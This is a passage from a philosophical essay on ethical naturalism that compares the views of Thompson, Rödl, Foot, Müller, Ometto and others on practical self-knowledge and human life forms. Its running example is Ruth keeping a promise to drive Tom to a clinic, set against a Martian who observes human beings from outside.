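If Tom asks Ruth why she is scraping the windscreen, she can say that she is getting the car ready so that she can get him to the clinic by nine. Getting Tom to the clinic is a finite end, which she has achieved once he is there. But when he asks why she is taking him at all, she says "because I promised". Keeping faith with people is an end she still has after keeping this promise. Rödl calls such an end infinite, because no single act completes it.

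Longuenesse reports that, for Rödl, the explanation can't stop at something Ruth wants, because desires are changing states and so can't hold a process together. Ruth may have wanted to help Tom when she offered, but by ten past eight her fingers hurt and she wishes she had kept quiet. If her desire to help were what made the scraping, the driving and the parking one action, they would stop being one action whenever she lost that desire. Her promise, however, is as good a reason at ten past eight as it was at eight.

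A follower of Hume could reply that some desires last, and that a standing wish to be a reliable neighbour might well survive a cold morning and keep Ruth going until nine. Rödl would have to say that this wish merely happens to last, and that once it fades it can't settle whether she should still drive. This is convincing about promises, since the point of a promise is that it still counts when the wish has gone. It is less convincing about making a cup of tea, because nothing has gone wrong when someone stops wanting tea and puts the kettle down.

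Ruth has more than one infinite end. If her daughter wakes with a fever on Thursday, caring for the child conflicts with keeping her word to Tom, and Ruth has to consider both together in deciding what to do. So these ends must belong to one order, which Rödl calls a practical life form. He calls it objective because it doesn't depend on what anybody happens to want.

Other animals live according to their life form without any conception of it. Rödl says that any living thing that acts according to a law of its own nature is in a way autonomous. Human beings are autonomous in a stronger sense, because they fall under their law by representing it in first-person thoughts. Ruth keeps her promise *because* promises are to be kept, and in representing this law she endorses it. Longuenesse points out that this changes the usual reading of Kant's idea that free beings give themselves the law. On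 the usual reading, a law is mine if I have freely chosen it. Ruth never chose that promises should bind her, but the law is still hers in Rödl's sense because of the form it has in her thinking.

Rödl's view comes very close to Thompson's claim that people's knowledge of how to live helps to make human life the kind of life it is, and it has the same gap. Callicles also asks what to do, and he orders his ends around large appetites. Rödl's argument concerns the shape that practical knowledge must have, and that shape doesn't determine whether promises belong in the order of a person's ends.

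### The person addressed as "you"

Ruth made her promise to Tom. He asked whether she could drive him, she said "I'll take you", and he accepted. In the last chapter of the book, Rödl argues that each of them knows the other spontaneously, as they know themselves.

Bruno reports that Rödl explains how "I" and "you" can express the same thought by comparing them with "today" and "yesterday". To express tomorrow the thought you express today with "today", you have to say "yesterday". Similarly, Ruth's "I am driving you" and Tom's "you are driving me" express one thought. In saying "you", Tom treats Ruth as someone who can answer him and who stands under the same order of reason and the same practical life form as he does. He doesn't first notice an object behind the steering wheel and then conclude from its behaviour that it is a thinker.

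If this is right, it supplies something that Thompson's argument lacks. The woman with toothache couldn't tell from her own pain whether the man beside her in the waiting room was like her, but Ruth, in dealing with Tom, would already know him as someone whose life has the same order as hers. In a 2014 paper, "Intentional Transaction", Rödl goes further and makes "I–you", which he calls "man's first word", prior to "I". He says nothing shows people that others share this form, because any dealing between two people relies on it from the start. Bruno notes that this is close to the view of the German idealist Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who held that a person discovers her own freedom when someone else calls on her to use it. He adds that Fichte still put "I" first.

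Longuenesse objects that Rödl defined spontaneous knowledge as knowledge of something by being it, but Ruth is not Tom. Rödl himself says that the relation between them is recognition, and recognising someone isn't being identical with her. Longuenesse asks whether it is enough to say that one knows the other as a further instance of a common order.

In his later work, Rödl begins to answer this. In a sale, he says, the seller knows what the buyer thinks by thinking his own side of it, since nobody can sell an apple to a person who isn't buying. So Ruth and Tom share the thought, even though they are different people. This extends the original definition, and Rödl would do better to admit it. It also leaves open how Ruth knows that there is a Tom. If the telephone line went dead just before she said "I'll take you", there is no agreement, and she can't tell this by examining her own half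 of it. Rödl may say that hearing Tom's "yes" is a means to making the agreement, as looking at the bricks was part of building the Lego penguin. But Ruth isn't making Tom in the way the builder was making the penguin.

### Does an order of reason cause anything?

Longuenesse's other objections are to the whole theory. Rödl holds that the order of reason is the ultimate cause of what people do and believe. Robert Brandom and Richard Moran disagree. They think the causes of action are attitudes, such as Ruth's belief that she promised. On their view, the order may settle which attitudes justify which actions, but it doesn't cause anything. Rödl replies that laws of nature are causes in the same way as the order of reason. For example, we can explain why a glass broke by saying that glass is brittle, which is a general truth about glass and not a particular event.

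Longuenesse suspects that Rödl is using "cause" in two senses. Brittleness and the order of reason can both figure in answers to the question "why?", but calling whatever answers such a question a cause doesn't help. Her point is a good one. The glass broke because it was brittle *and* someone dropped it, and Brandom and Moran are asking about what corresponds to the dropping. Rödl could appeal to Anscombe's formal cause and say that the order of reason makes Ruth's movements a case of keeping a promise. But then he would no longer be contradicting anyone who says that Ruth's belief got her out of the house.

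Longuenesse also wonders whether someone could explain the whole of first-person thought in other terms. Rödl warns that a scientist who gave up the concept of action would destroy one source of the power to say "I", and he calls this "logical self-annihilation". Longuenesse replies that the concepts "action" and "I" might be illusions that we can't do without or, more charitably, necessary ways of presenting to ourselves something that natural laws explain.

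Anyone who believes the illusion theory because of the evidence has to treat her own reasoning as part of the illusion while relying on it, since believing something on evidence is one of the two things that Rödl says people know of themselves spontaneously. The charitable version avoids this problem because it doesn't say that first-person thoughts are false. Ruth may really be keeping a promise even if there is also a full account of the morning in terms of nerves and muscles. As Longuenesse says, showing that we need these concepts doesn't rule that out.

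### "I am of no kind"

In 2007 Rödl still treated self-conscious subjects as material things with a special sort of life. He had doubts about this fairly early. Rödl's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a German paper of 2010 whose title asks whether practical knowledge of the human life form is a contradiction. The Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Sebastian Rödl* gives his description of the project he worked on during a year as a fellow there a few years later. Reason is a form of life, he says, but we can't understand it by starting with life in general and adding reason, because reason informs every aspect of a human life, so that even our eating differs from a cow's.

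Rödl broke with his earlier view in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018). In the introduction to Conant and Mulder's *Reading Rödl* (2024), a collection of essays on that book, Jesse Mulder explains that Rödl had earlier set rational beings apart as one region of a larger natural world, with its own kind of causality. Rödl now thinks that what thought knows of itself cannot be knowledge of one region among others. Schwenkler, reviewing *Reading Rödl*, quotes Rödl's complaint about the "lingering naturalism" of his 2007 book and traces that naturalism to the assumption that "I" refers.

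Adrian Haddock, one of the contributors, shows why that assumption causes trouble. Ruth and Tom both think that the clinic opens at nine. Suppose that part of what each thinks is "I think that the clinic opens at nine". If Ruth's "I" refers to her in a way that only she can, then Tom can't think what she thinks, and each of them is confined to a "windowless world". To avoid this, Rödl denies that "I" picks out one thinker as opposed to others. He still accepts that Ruth, a human being who sweats and eats, does the thinking. But he answers "I am of no kind" to the question of what she is insofar as she thinks.

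Schwenkler asks whether a person isn't still an instance of the general kind *human*, and whether that isn't one kind of animal among others. Rödl told him that he would reject these apparent truisms, at least in that wording. A reader who isn't convinced that every thought contains an "I think" can avoid Haddock's problem more easily, by holding that Ruth and Tom think the same thing about the clinic and that each can also think of themselves as thinking it.

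### Why the good is not natural

Rödl (2024) turns this against Foot and Thompson in *Non-Natural Goodness*, a chapter of a Ljubljana volume on the good in Kant and Hegel. He asks what "good" can mean when a person works out what it is good to do, and tries several answers.

Rödl thinks consequentialism, the view that acts are good for what they bring about, is stuck in a regress. Cutting a slice of bread well is good because it makes for a good sandwich, but then the sandwich's goodness needs explaining too. If the answer is always some further end, the explanation is never complete. The regress stops only where things are means and ends for each other. In a living body, for example, the heart and lungs keep each other going, so the body doesn't need a purpose outside itself.

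An animal also acts as a whole, as when a chimpanzee, and not some part of it, grasps a strawberry. Perhaps, then, the good is whatever keeps this animal alive. Rödl finds this idea in Thomas Hobbes, for whom reason commands each man to preserve his own life and gives him a right to anything that might help. He calls the doctrine "infinitely superior to utilitarianism", which treats animals and their pleasure as something to promote, although an animal is already an end. But he also thinks it describes evil, because other people then matter to Hobbes's man about as much as a fly matters to a cat.

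Individual animals come from other animals and die, but the species continues. Rödl, following Hegel, calls this the genus process. An ant that dies defending its colony is acting well, because an ant has no good apart from the life of its kind. Could a human being's good be like this? Anscombe's account of why people need promises has the same form as a description of what leaf-cutter ants need. But Anscombe saw that even if it is necessary *that people keep* promises, a person may still ask whether it is necessary *to keep* a particular one. Anscombe answers that a person can have a purpose which she can achieve only by acting well. Rödl complains that Anscombe doesn't say what the purpose is.

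If the good of the species is merely a fact about the species, it gives Ruth no reason to leave her warm kitchen. Why should she sacrifice herself, as he puts it, "at the altar of the species"? Likewise, Foot's anthropologist can admit that his will is defective as a human will and still ask why that should matter to him.

Thompson avoids this problem, as Rödl acknowledges. For Thompson, the thought that one must keep a promise is already knowledge of the human form, so there is no step to it from a fact about human beings. Rödl describes such a thought as "humanity thinking humanity". Someone who thinks that promises are to be kept knows that everyone is to think so, as the seller of an apple knows the buyer's thought in thinking his own. Rödl doesn't mean that humanity is a further thinker. Kant similarly defined a practical law as one that people know to bind everyone.

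Rödl's objection is that Thompson can't hold this view and also say that the form is natural. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. A natural kind of animal exists only in a process, in which individuals come from others, replace them and die.
2. When someone thinks that something is to be done, she thinks it as a member of a whole that includes everyone.
3. Her thought by itself makes her a member of this whole, without any process of birth and replacement.
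4. So the whole to which she belongs in practical thought is not a natural kind.
5. Since she can't think such a thought without belonging, it isn't one kind next to others either. Rödl compares it to being, which is not a kind of thing.

The last step does not clearly follow. "Here" always picks out the place where the speaker is, but that place is still one among others. Thompson's concept of the human being works the same way, since whoever uses it bears the form she is thinking of but may still wonder about Martians. Thompson can also reject the first step. Given his argument against Mayr, he needn't agree that reproduction is what makes a life form general.

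Rödl's second step is stronger. If "everyone" in Ruth's thought covers all those who can think it with her, then it would include a Martian who made her a sincere promise, and the boundary of the human species would play no role in her reasoning. Thompson will reply that the boundary limits her thought without appearing in it, as English grammar limits what she can say even if she has never heard of another language. The two philosophers disagree about whether reasons are limited in this way.

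### What remains of a life form

Rödl knows that his conclusion may sound absurd, given that human beings eat, breed and die. He replies by returning to the dividing cell, which Thompson used to move from chemistry to life. Rödl thinks the move from animal life to human life requires the same change, because the biology of eating and breeding doesn't settle what human beings are doing when they do these things.

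So Rödl keeps a good deal of the structure. He still says that the idea of the good is the idea of life, and that something general makes sense of what an individual does, which she can live up to or fail to. He compares the relation between human life and animal life to the relation between soul and body, which for him are not two things. Parents and children, brothers and sisters, and people who work together stand in relations that belong to the life of a species, and he says that in their "truth" these relations are the activity of humanity as it thinks itself.

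Thompson allows for Martians with standards of their own, but Rödl denies that human life is one kind of life, with standards that would differ for another kind. He therefore agrees with part of the complaint that it is arbitrary to favour one's own species, because he thinks practical thought doesn't favour any species. But he dismisses the wish to extend benevolence to worms and river banks as narcissism.

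Rödl says that the good is justice and love, and that both "negate" natural life, but he leaves the positive account of such a life "for another occasion". This is a weakness in his case against Foot, who can at least say what promises do for people and why a life without them would go badly. Rödl explains why that can't be Ruth's whole reason, but not why justice requires her to keep promises.

### What each of them says people know

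The differences are easiest to see side by side. The columns for Rödl are separate because his 2007 and 2024 views are incompatible.

| | Thompson | Rödl in 2007 | Rödl in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know | General truths about the human life form, including what counts as a reason for human beings. There may be other life forms with other reasons. | What they are doing or believe, and why, together with the order of ends or grounds that explains it. | What it is good to do, for everyone. This is not a truth about any species. |
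| How they know it | By bearing the form and exercising its powers, including reason. The knowledge is part of the life it describes. | By being the one who acts or believes. The reasoning that settles what to do is knowledge of the action. | By thinking about what to do. In thinking it, each knows that everyone is to think the same. |
| Who knows it | Human beings whose practical understanding has developed well. | Anyone who acts or believes for reasons, and anyone she can address as "you". | Anyone who thinks practically, but not as a member of one kind of animal. |

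Thompson's starting point lets him count feeling as well as reasoning as a source of knowledge of the human form. A hungry woman knows something about her kind on his account, but not on Rödl's, or not in the same way. However, synaesthesia, which only some people have, is not a problem for Rödl, because he begins with thoughts that already include everyone and never argues that what one person finds in herself must belong to everyone.

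They also disagree about what Thompson's Martian could know. For Thompson, the Martian who writes that human beings keep their promises is concerned with the same life as Ruth, just as the brother in the hall was concerned with the same action as his sister. The later Rödl thinks the Martian has described a practice, as someone might describe the habits of ants, and that what Ruth knows when she picks up the scraper isn't in his notes under any description.

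## Whether a natural norm can be known practically

On Thompson's view, the Martian who notes that human beings keep their promises and Ruth, who thinks that promises are to be kept, know the same fact in different ways. Rödl denies this in his later work, but by then he had also given up the idea that the human good is natural. Philosophers who want to keep that idea can also doubt that the Martian and Ruth know the same fact.

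Dawa Ometto raises this question as a sympathiser in *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, a chapter in Kietzmann's *Teleological Structures in Human Life* (2023), the first collection of essays on the German philosopher Anselm Müller. Ometto thinks that Foot failed to connect facts about human nature with what a person has reason to do. Müller and others have tried to make this connection, but Ometto argues that their attempts fail at much the same point.

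### Foot's answer to "Why should I?"

Suppose Foot's derivation of promise-keeping from human needs succeeds, and Ruth follows every step and comes to believe that human beings keep their promises and that anyone who doesn't has a defective will. She could still go back indoors out of the cold instead of keeping her promise, without contradicting herself, much as a man can accept that short sight is a defect and never visit an optician. Eckert lists this gap between scientific and moral knowledge among the usual objections to Foot and Thompson.

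Foot considers this problem in *Natural Goodness*, where she imagines a sceptic who asks why he should do what a good person must do. She thinks he can mean only two things. He may want to know what is wrong with breaking promises, in which case we can show him why people who break them act badly. Or he may want to know why he should act well at all, in which case we can show him that acting well and acting rationally are connected concepts, so he is asking for a reason to do what he has reason to do. If he still says "But why should I?", Foot thinks we may ask what he means by "should". Voorhoeve describes this as typical of Foot, who was wary of assuming that questions like "Why should I do what is right and good?" make sense just because philosophers keep asking them.

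Her reply relies on her remark that human beings "go for what they see as good". This is the guise of the good thesis, which holds that whatever people do intentionally, they do because they see it as good in some way. If that is true, it does seem absurd to ask why one should do what is good.

According to Ometto, Müller's sceptic admits that he ought to keep his promise, in Foot's sense of "ought", but denies that this tells him how to act. Foot has given him reason to *believe* something, but she expects him to *do* something. He may believe that human beings keep their promises, that a good human life depends on it and that he, being human, ought to do the same. It follows that he would be a defective human being if he didn't, but this is only another belief.

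Hlobil and Nieswandt argue in *Foot without Achilles' Heel* that Foot, though she might seem to need an obligation to be a good human being, neither assumes one nor derives other obligations from it. If they are right, she doesn't have to explain where such an obligation comes from, and she can say that Ruth's reason for going out is simply that she promised. But then Foot's account of why human beings need promises plays no part in Ruth's reasoning, and someone has to explain how the two are connected.

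### A wolf that can think

McDowell had already made the point with a story in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). Wolves hunt in packs, and Foot says that a wolf which feeds without joining the hunt is defective. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason and can now consider doing things that wolves don't normally do. The wolf realises that he could hang back during the hunt and still take his share of the meat, and he asks why he should join in. He can agree that wolves, himself included, need to cooperate and still ask what to do. McDowell concludes that a creature with reason can step back from the nature of its species and ask whether to follow it.

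McDowell also makes a logical point with an example from Anscombe. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, and I am a human being, but it doesn't follow that I have thirty-two teeth. Natural-historical judgments remain true despite exceptions. This protected Foot's theory against statistical objections, but it also means that we can't infer from such a judgment what an individual will or must do. By Thompson's rule, we can infer that an individual who differs is defective, but the wolf can accept this and still stay behind.

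It is fair to object that the wolf in this story acquires reason while everything else about wolves stays the same. "The wolf hunts in packs" described animals that never deliberate. If deliberating were part of how wolves live, a natural history of wolves would have to include what they treat as reasons, and the hunger of the pack might well be one of them. Human beings have always deliberated, so the lone thinking wolf is a poor model for them. But the question remains, because Callicles belongs to a species that deliberates and he asks what the wolf asks. If we told him that sound human beings don't find the question difficult, he could accept that as another fact about the species and still ask it.

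McDowell holds that a good upbringing opens people's eyes to reasons such as promises, and that they can see these reasons without a theory of the species. Frey (2018), in *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, objects that a view of this kind makes being good largely a matter of luck. Someone who grew up under unjust laws would seem doomed to remain ignorant of her own nature, and it would be hard to blame her for what she did in ignorance.

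Frey thinks naturalists face a dilemma. If they stress that the norms of the species are objective, they don't show how these norms enter into anyone's deliberation. If they say that people know through their virtues how to live, this knowledge is practical, but it is unclear how it can be knowledge of facts about a life form, which a non-human knower might also discover. She doesn't think naturalists can give up such facts. If they agreed with constructivists that practical judgments constitute the reality they are about, they would no longer have a distinct view.

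### The rabbit and the carrot

Ometto blames Foot's mistake on the word "good". A rabbit that sees a carrot goes and eats it without understanding that carrots are good for it, or that it is eating this one because rabbits eat carrots. A zoologist understands both, but the zoologist's understanding doesn't help to explain why the rabbit is eating. Ruth's own understanding of why she is scraping the windscreen, however, is part of why she is scraping it. Ometto takes the guise of the good thesis to be about this kind of explanation, in which people act because they judge that something is the thing to do.

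In that sense, "good" means only "to be done". It names what deliberation is looking for, as "true" names what we are looking for when we wonder whether the chemist's is open, and it gives no more help in finding it. Foot needs the word to mean "good in a member of one's species". So there are two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Human beings do what they judge is to be done.
- Human beings do what they judge to be naturally good in human beings.

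The first claim holds of anyone who acts for reasons, whatever she thinks those reasons are. The second would close Foot's gap, but the sceptic asks why he should believe it. Ometto suggests that Foot may have treated the second claim as a further natural-historical judgment, as if it were a fact about the human will that it follows what the intellect finds out about human nature.

That wouldn't help, because it makes Ruth too much like the rabbit. She would judge that promise-keeping is naturally good, and then she would find herself holding the scraper. A Martian could explain how the judgment led to the movement, but Ruth would see no connection. Foot wanted to describe people who act on their conception of the good, but here that conception would only cause them to move. Ometto admits that he is speculating about why Foot overlooked the difference, but his argument against the second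 claim doesn't depend on whether he is right about her.

### "I promised, so I'll do it"

Müller (2004), in *Acting well*, says that he owes most of his philosophical training to Anscombe, and that nobody has influenced his moral philosophy more than Foot. His repair starts with how a person like Ruth reasons. If facts about the species came into it, she would reason like this:

1. Human beings keep their promises.
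2. I am a human being.
3. I promised to drive Tom.
4. So I'll drive him.

Müller thinks she goes straight from the third line to the fourth. She promised, so she'll do it. It would be odd if she got up to scrape the ice because the human species couldn't manage without promises. We'd expect a person of good faith to be thinking about what she told Tom.

A logical point also supports Müller. *Acting well* refers to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from the others. Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another, and so on forever. Readers usually take the dialogue to show that a rule of inference isn't a further premise, and that people demonstrate their grasp of it by drawing the conclusion. Similarly, if Ruth needed to be told that human beings keep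 their promises, she would also need to be told what to do about it, and she would be no better off than the wolf.

For Müller, Ruth's knowledge lies in her readiness to treat a promise as a reason, not in a premise she reasons from. He calls this an awareness of what to treat as a reason for what, and the term "connatural knowledge" refers to it. If Tom asks, she can put it into words by saying that promises are to be kept. Although that sentence is general, she is using it to say how she has answered the question of what to do, not to describe a species.

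Ruth hasn't derived this principle from anything. Müller follows Aquinas, who called the natural disposition to grasp such principles *synderesis*. Müller thinks that a human mind that develops well comes to recognise them, much as newly hatched sea turtles, which need the ocean, instinctively head for it. Ruth's knowledge of how to act isn't quite what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge, which is an agent's knowledge of what she is doing.

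This adds detail to Thompson's proposal. A Martian can explain why Ruth is scraping her windscreen by saying that she is keeping a promise, as human beings do. He needn't feel bound by promises to say this, just as a biologist who explains where the hatchlings are going needn't want to go there. Ruth can explain her own action without any anthropology. On Müller's view, "human beings keep their promises" describes, from the outside, the commitment that she expresses by saying "promises are to be kept".

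Müller can also explain why it is rational to keep a promise when nothing more will come of it. Someone who takes cough medicine acts for a result. Ruth acts because of something she said last week, which is puzzling if rational people always act for results. According to Ometto, Müller thinks both are rational for the same reason, which is that human goodness includes responding to both kinds of reason.

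Müller's position is also less vulnerable than Foot's to doubts about what human beings need. In *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, a review of the collection that contains Müller's essay on the sceptic, Settegast (2019) reports Müller's worry that human life may be too complex and varied for anyone to demonstrate that a particular moral requirement is necessary for it. Some requirements, such as the prohibition on murder, may also have what Anscombe called a mystical value, which their usefulness doesn't capture. If Ruth knows directly that promises are to be kept, she doesn't need philosophers to settle these questions first. Müller would ask the sceptic whether he really doesn't know, "not even dimly", rather than offer him reasons.

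### Starting points and transformed powers

Frey also turns to Aquinas, but to explain what people want. She argues that practical reasoning works out how to achieve or preserve ends, so it can't begin unless someone already wants something. There must therefore be ends that people don't arrive at by reasoning. For Frey, these are very general goods of a good human life, and Settegast mentions health, family, friendship and virtue. Practical reason orders them into some conception of how to live and then applies that conception to particular situations. Frey holds that people can't doubt these ends without making practical thought unintelligible, and she calls practical thought "practical self-knowledge of human form".

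She denies that people know these goods because they feel drawn to them, since that would make knowledge of the good like noticing an itch. Knowing and wanting arise together, but if either is logically prior, it is knowing.

Frey's argument shows that practical reasoning must have some starting points, but not which ones, and Callicles could start from his large appetites. Ometto adds that someone who accepts Frey's claim that practical reasoning requires knowing what is good without reasoning, but can't make sense of such knowledge, may conclude that people have no practical knowledge at all.

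Matthias Haase addresses a different part of the problem in "Practically Self-Conscious Life" (2018), which appeared in the same collection. As Settegast explains it, other living things act *in accordance with* their life form, whereas human beings act *from* an understanding of theirs. Haase asks how human goodness can be special in this way and still be a kind of natural goodness. He considers three models, which he calls abstractive, additive and transformative, and accepts only the transformative one. It comes from Aristotle, who thought that "life" doesn't mean the same for plants, animals and rational beings. Animals take in food as plants do, but being able to see their food changes how they do it. Reason changes the powers that human beings share with animals at least as much as perception changes feeding.

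McDowell's thinking wolf illustrates the problem with an additive model. It has a wolf's nature, with reason added on top to criticise that nature. On Haase's model, a rational creature has no such unreasoning nature underneath for reason to approve. Settegast doubts that Haase is right to describe Rosalind Hursthouse's naturalism as additive, since Hursthouse stresses how much reason transforms human life.

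### Ometto's dilemma

According to Müller and Frey, when Ruth thinks that promises are to be kept, she knows that keeping promises is good. Ometto asks what "good" means here and finds only two answers.

Suppose it means that promise-keeping is naturally good in human beings. The Martian knows this too, and Müller insists that knowing it in the Martian's way moves nobody to keep a promise. Perhaps, then, Ruth is committed to keeping promises because human beings are naturally like that, and she is aware of the commitment from inside. But then she resembles a talking turtle, aware of a principle that would operate in her whether or not she knew of it. Similarly, a man who jumps at the sight of a spider knows without observation what made him jump, but he didn't jump for a reason. Ruth's knowledge would meet neither Anscombe's requirement that it be "the cause of what it understands" nor Frey's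 requirement that it come before inclination.

It still doesn't help if Ruth also knows that human reason generally leads people towards what is good for their kind. She could read this in the Martian's notes, and it doesn't explain how she can act on the thought that keeping promises in particular is good.

Now suppose that Ruth's knowledge comes first, so that human beings keep their promises because they know that promises are to be kept. Thompson suggests this when he says that such knowledge helps to make human life what it is. Ruth's knowledge of her commitment would then be like the woman's knowledge that she is taking a camera upstairs. But Ruth would know in this way only that she is committed to keeping promises. If she were committed to dodging her obligations, she would know that in the same way, so this knowledge doesn't show that her commitment is the right one.

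The comparison with the camera fails because the woman on the stairs doesn't have to find out what she is doing, since that depends on what she intends. Ruth's commitment to keeping promises, however, doesn't make it true that promises are to be kept. She thinks that she has got this right and that she could have got it wrong.

Ometto also explains why nobody notices the difference. Reasoning about means makes it easy to see how an action can appear good, because the means is good in virtue of the end. If it is good to get Tom to the clinic by nine, then it is good to scrape the windscreen, because that is a way of getting him there. Ruth can't see keeping her promise as good in this way, because it isn't a means to a further end, and scraping the windscreen looked good to her only in light of that promise.

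Naturalists can't settle for knowledge of one's own commitments, since they would then have no reply to a constructivist. But Ometto denies only that anyone has explained how the knowledge that promises are to be kept can both produce its object, as knowledge of one's action does, and answer to a standard set by human nature. He doesn't deny that people have this knowledge, or that they have it without having studied human beings.

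### Can the naturalists reply?

Ometto rejects a reply Müller could make, that Ruth doesn't need to see promise-keeping as good. On this view, people see the ends they want as good, but treating a promise as a reason is a way of reasoning, not an end. A person who adopts it leads an honest life without judging the principle itself. Ometto objects that if Ruth reasons from "I promised" to "I'll drive him", she must take the inference to be valid, and so must think that reasoning this way leads to correct conclusions about what to do. This raises the question of what entitles her to think so.

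The tortoise could help Müller again here. Someone who knows that a shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday may infer that it is shut. She also takes this inference to be valid, but she can't defend it without using the same sort of reasoning. If people can know things by inference anyway, a good reasoner can't need an independent justification for every pattern she follows.

This seems right, but Callicles has a rival to Ruth's inference, while hardly anyone has a rival to the inference about Sunday. "I am stronger, so I'll take more" comes as naturally to him as "I promised, so I'll do it" comes to her. Müller would say that Callicles' mind has not developed well, but he can't show this by appealing to the tortoise.

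Müller also holds that acting well requires at least a rough conception of what makes a life go well. Having such a conception may not show Ruth that she is right, since Callicles has one too. In *Having the Meaning of Life in View*, Hlobil argues that such a conception can't supply a person with ultimate ends when she deliberates, and that its role can't be merely to provide a standard for assessing her reasoning. If he is right, Müller can't use it as the missing premise.

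The naturalist could instead accept that Ruth can't see what makes her right, and say that a sound understanding gives her knowledge whether or not she can show that it is sound. Ometto mentions a position like this but doubts that naturalists want it. They have some reason to want it, because the match between her commitment and the human form would then be reliable, like good eyesight, and not an accident. But sight takes in what is already there. If Ruth's knowledge of the good works like sight, it is practical only in the sense that it moves her to act, and it does nothing to make promise-keeping good. The naturalist could still say that ethical knowledge doesn't depend on observation, but would have to give up the comparison with Anscombe.

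Thompson's comparison between life forms and languages could preserve more of that idea. No single speaker makes a word order correct, but English would have no rule about word order if its speakers in general had no grasp of one. Perhaps Ruth's commitment is also subject to a standard that she didn't set but that exists only because human beings recognise it.

This is probably the best answer to Ometto, but it has two problems. First, the woman in Anscombe's example makes happen what she knows is happening on the stairs, but no single person's knowledge makes it true that promises are to be kept, so the comparison with Anscombe now holds only for human beings taken together. Second, nobody thinks the French are mistaken when they put most adjectives after the noun, but Ruth does think a nation of promise-breakers would be mistaken. Thompson could call the promise-breakers deformed, but Callicles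 says the same of the just man, and the comparison with language doesn't show who is right.

Frey has a more direct account of how Ruth can see promise-keeping as good. If friendship and virtue are ends that nobody can coherently doubt, then Ruth can see her trip to the clinic as part of a life that contains them. The promise does then get its goodness from something else, but as a part gets it from a whole, not as a means gets it from an end. Yet even if nobody can doubt these ends, that might be only because of how human minds work, which would return us to the turtle. Frey can reply that without these ends there would be no practical thinking, and therefore no one to raise the doubt. That reply would be strong if it covered fidelity and justice, but a person can want health, a family and some friends, and reason intelligibly about how to get them, while cheating strangers.

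Haase can object to how Ometto sets up the problem. Ometto models the natural explanation of Ruth's commitment on the explanation of the hatchling's crawl, in which what the animal understands plays no part. If reason transforms the whole of human life, there is no such explanation of why people keep promises. "Human beings keep their promises" would then describe what people do from an understanding of how to live, so one couldn't first state the natural fact and then ask how Ruth comes to be aware of it. This improves on Müller's comparison of *synderesis* with the turtle's instinct. But it doesn't yet explain how people who act from an understanding of their form can tell that they have understood it correctly.

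Haase borrows Marx's word *Gattungswesen* for the general category of practically self-conscious life, of which human beings may be only one species. He proposes that such creatures maintain themselves and reproduce in a way that means their wills need not always conflict. Justice might therefore hold in every rational species and perhaps between them, whereas Thompson allowed for rational creatures that have no place for it. Unlike Müller and Frey, Haase would be offering a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone happens to be committed to.

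The standard is rather weak, though, because a society in which the strong took what they wanted and the weak had learned to agree would contain no conflict of wills. Settegast also worries that Haase may have begun to adopt a Kantian position, because the ground of justice is now rational life as such and not the human life form. Rödl reached a similar position. If Haase has to adopt it to answer Ometto, then what Ruth knows isn't specifically a *human* norm.

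### Sharing in human living

At the end of his chapter, Ometto suggests that Thompson may have misdescribed people's knowledge of their own form, not that they have none. Thompson started from the idea that an agent and an onlooker know the same action in two ways, and inferred that human beings and Martians might know the same norm in two ways. Ometto thinks this inference fails because natural principles and a person's reasons explain behaviour differently. When a natural principle explains what an animal does, the animal's nature comes first and its behaviour only manifests it. When a person's reasons explain what she does, the explanation is true partly because she judges it to be. Ometto therefore doubts that there is a single norm for both Ruth and the Martian to know.

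He then questions Thompson's assumption that the brother in the hall knows his sister's action purely from outside because he isn't carrying the camera himself. Perhaps the brother can know what she is doing only because they share in the activity of living self-consciously as human beings. The brother, too, has gone upstairs to fetch things, changed his mind on the landing and forgotten what he came for. If so, his knowledge of her action is closer to her own than Thompson supposed, and people would understand one another's actions and their own form through the same shared life. Anyone who didn't share that life, including the Martian, might then be unable to know either.

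The suggestion has some appeal, because the brother doesn't see a body moving upwards and then add the hypothesis that it has a purpose. But he may rely on something more general than Ometto's phrase implies. He has to know what it is to do one thing in order to do another, and a Martian who packs his instruments in order to visit Earth knows this too. To show that only human beings can understand human actions, Ometto would need a further argument that acting for reasons takes a special shape in human life, and he offers the idea only as speculation.

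It also does not resolve his own dilemma, because Callicles shares in human living as fully as Ruth does. If he walked past her car at eight in the morning, he would know at once what she was doing and why, but he would think her a fool.

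## What an outside observer of human beings would lack

The Martian investigator in Thompson's lecture learns by observation that human beings feel pain, get hungry and think, all of which Ruth can work out from her own case. Thompson says that the Martian would know "the self-same facts" from outside, just as Ruth, with a good enough telescope, could know the corresponding facts about Martians. The Martian's position is ordinary, since everyone is an outside observer of every kind of creature except her own.

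According to this text, the Martian lacks a way of knowing about human beings, but no facts about them. Similarly, a blind man can't see that a table is square, but he can know it by feeling his way around the table. Debus, arguing against Rödl, imagines lifting her arm in front of a mirror. She knows that she is lifting it because she is doing it, and she can also see it in the mirror. Without the mirror she would have one fewer way of knowing, but she would still know that her arm was going up.

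### Derivative and incomplete

One might object that the Martian's knowledge is derivative, meaning that he could not have it unless someone else had knowledge of another kind. One might also object that it is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something that can be known. Neither objection implies the other, though it is tempting to infer one from the other.

Suppose two sisters invent a card game while their brother listens behind the door and writes down the rules. The game has rules only because the sisters understand them, so his knowledge derives from theirs. His knowledge of the rules may still be complete, and he may even work out that whoever deals first always wins, which the sisters haven't noticed.

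The jellyfish expert's knowledge is incomplete. Thompson says her monograph will contain "only the tip of this iceberg", because the natural history of a kind extends into the smallest biochemical detail. But her knowledge doesn't derive from the jellyfish's own, since they know nothing about how they live.

So even if the Martian's knowledge of human beings depends on what human beings know, it takes a further argument to show that his notes leave something out.

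### The Martian's chapter on promises

Pain and thought are easy cases for the Martian. Thompson is discussing capacities like these when he writes about the self-same facts. When he later turns to ethics, he makes a remark that is hard to reconcile with that passage. He says we have "no way of judging" which practical thoughts are sound in a human being except by our own practical judgments, and the Martian has no human judgments to apply.

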